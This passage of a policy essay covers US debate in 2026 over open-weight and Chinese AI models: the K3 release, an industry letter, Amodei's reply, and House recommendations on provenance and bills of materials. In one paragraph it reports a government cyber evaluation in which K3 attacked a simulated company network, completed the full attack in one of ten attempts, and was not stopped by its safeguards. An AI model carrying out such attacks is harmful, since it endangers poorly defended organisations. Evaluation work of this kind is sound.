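Laws on physical materials also still apply when someone has the weights. A person with a model that explains how to grow a pathogen still needs the pathogen, equipment and somewhere to work, so the controls on select agents remain a separate obstacle. A hacker needs only a computer and a connection, so there is no similar obstacle to a cyberattack.

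### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026, American politicians began to argue about a different kind of use rule, which would limit the models American companies could run. Moonshot AI introduced K3 on July 16 and promised to publish its weights by July 27. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the model shook Silicon Valley by performing nearly as well as American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered several responses, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models.

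K3 was less impressive as a hacking tool. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Nobody was defending the network, so the test suggests a danger to small, badly protected organisations rather than to a large bank.

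On July 24 a group of technology companies published a letter defending open weights. It had 32 signers that day, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026), and 235 by early August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The signers argued that open models lower costs, increase competition and let companies keep control of their data. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

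Many signers make money from open models by selling chips, renting out servers or building products. Anthropic, which makes money from closed models, did not sign. Critics, including David Sacks, accused it of using safety to protect its business.

Amodei replied on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models. He argued that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ban would protect companies like Anthropic from competition, but criminals could still download the same files. He preferred controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models before release.

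He also rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely, and gave the example of biology, where defences take years. The letter is more convincing on cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models to fix flaws, although many organisations are slow to install the fixes.

Amodei's point about bad actors is correct, but criminals are only one reason to worry about Chinese models. An essay in War on the Rocks lists four dangers: hidden flaws in the models, spying, help for malicious people, and damage to American industry. It recommends a separate remedy for each. Banning use by American companies would not stop malicious people from using the models, but it could reduce the other three dangers. The risk of spying depends on how a company uses a model. A Chinese company's app can send users' data to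 China, whereas a company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers does not have to send the developer anything.

Open models have become better at hacking since July. AISI had found that the best open models in its tests were four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In September the US government's testers called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do and not only by how far behind they are. This is sensible, because an old model is still as dangerous to a weakly protected hospital after a better one comes out.

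Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. This is some evidence against the most urgent warnings, but a month is a short time, and victims often never learn which model an attacker used.

On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. The chairs compared Chinese models to telephone network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that models are harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other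 products.

For example, Bot Mutiny reports that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot AI, and that this became public only after an outside developer recognised the original. The comparison with Huawei is weaker on removal, because replacing a model doesn't require physical work on masts. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that replacing one deeply embedded Chinese model could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately.

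The chairs recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but did not recommend a general ban. Their 12 recommendations also include building up American open models as an alternative, creating a standard for recording where a model came from, and introducing an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

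Some of this would extend existing policy. The Defense Department and other agencies already ban Chinese models from government systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*. The proposed No Adversarial AI Act would permanently bar federal agencies from buying or running models from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, as PYMNTS reported.

These limits would be much easier to enforce than a rule for everyone with a computer. The government knows who its contractors are, can require them to declare which models they use, and can cancel a contract if they lie. Operators of power grids and water systems are also known companies, many of them already regulated. But a contractor cannot declare its models accurately if a supplier has renamed a Chinese model without telling it. The tests that identify a model's parent could help, and a bill of materials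 would make the supplier responsible for disclosing the model's origin.

The software industry replied on December 2. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance stressed benefits across many industries, including lower AI costs. Those benefits are a strong argument against banning all commercial use, but a weaker one against limiting the software that controls a power station, because the operator can afford to pay more for a model whose origin it knows.
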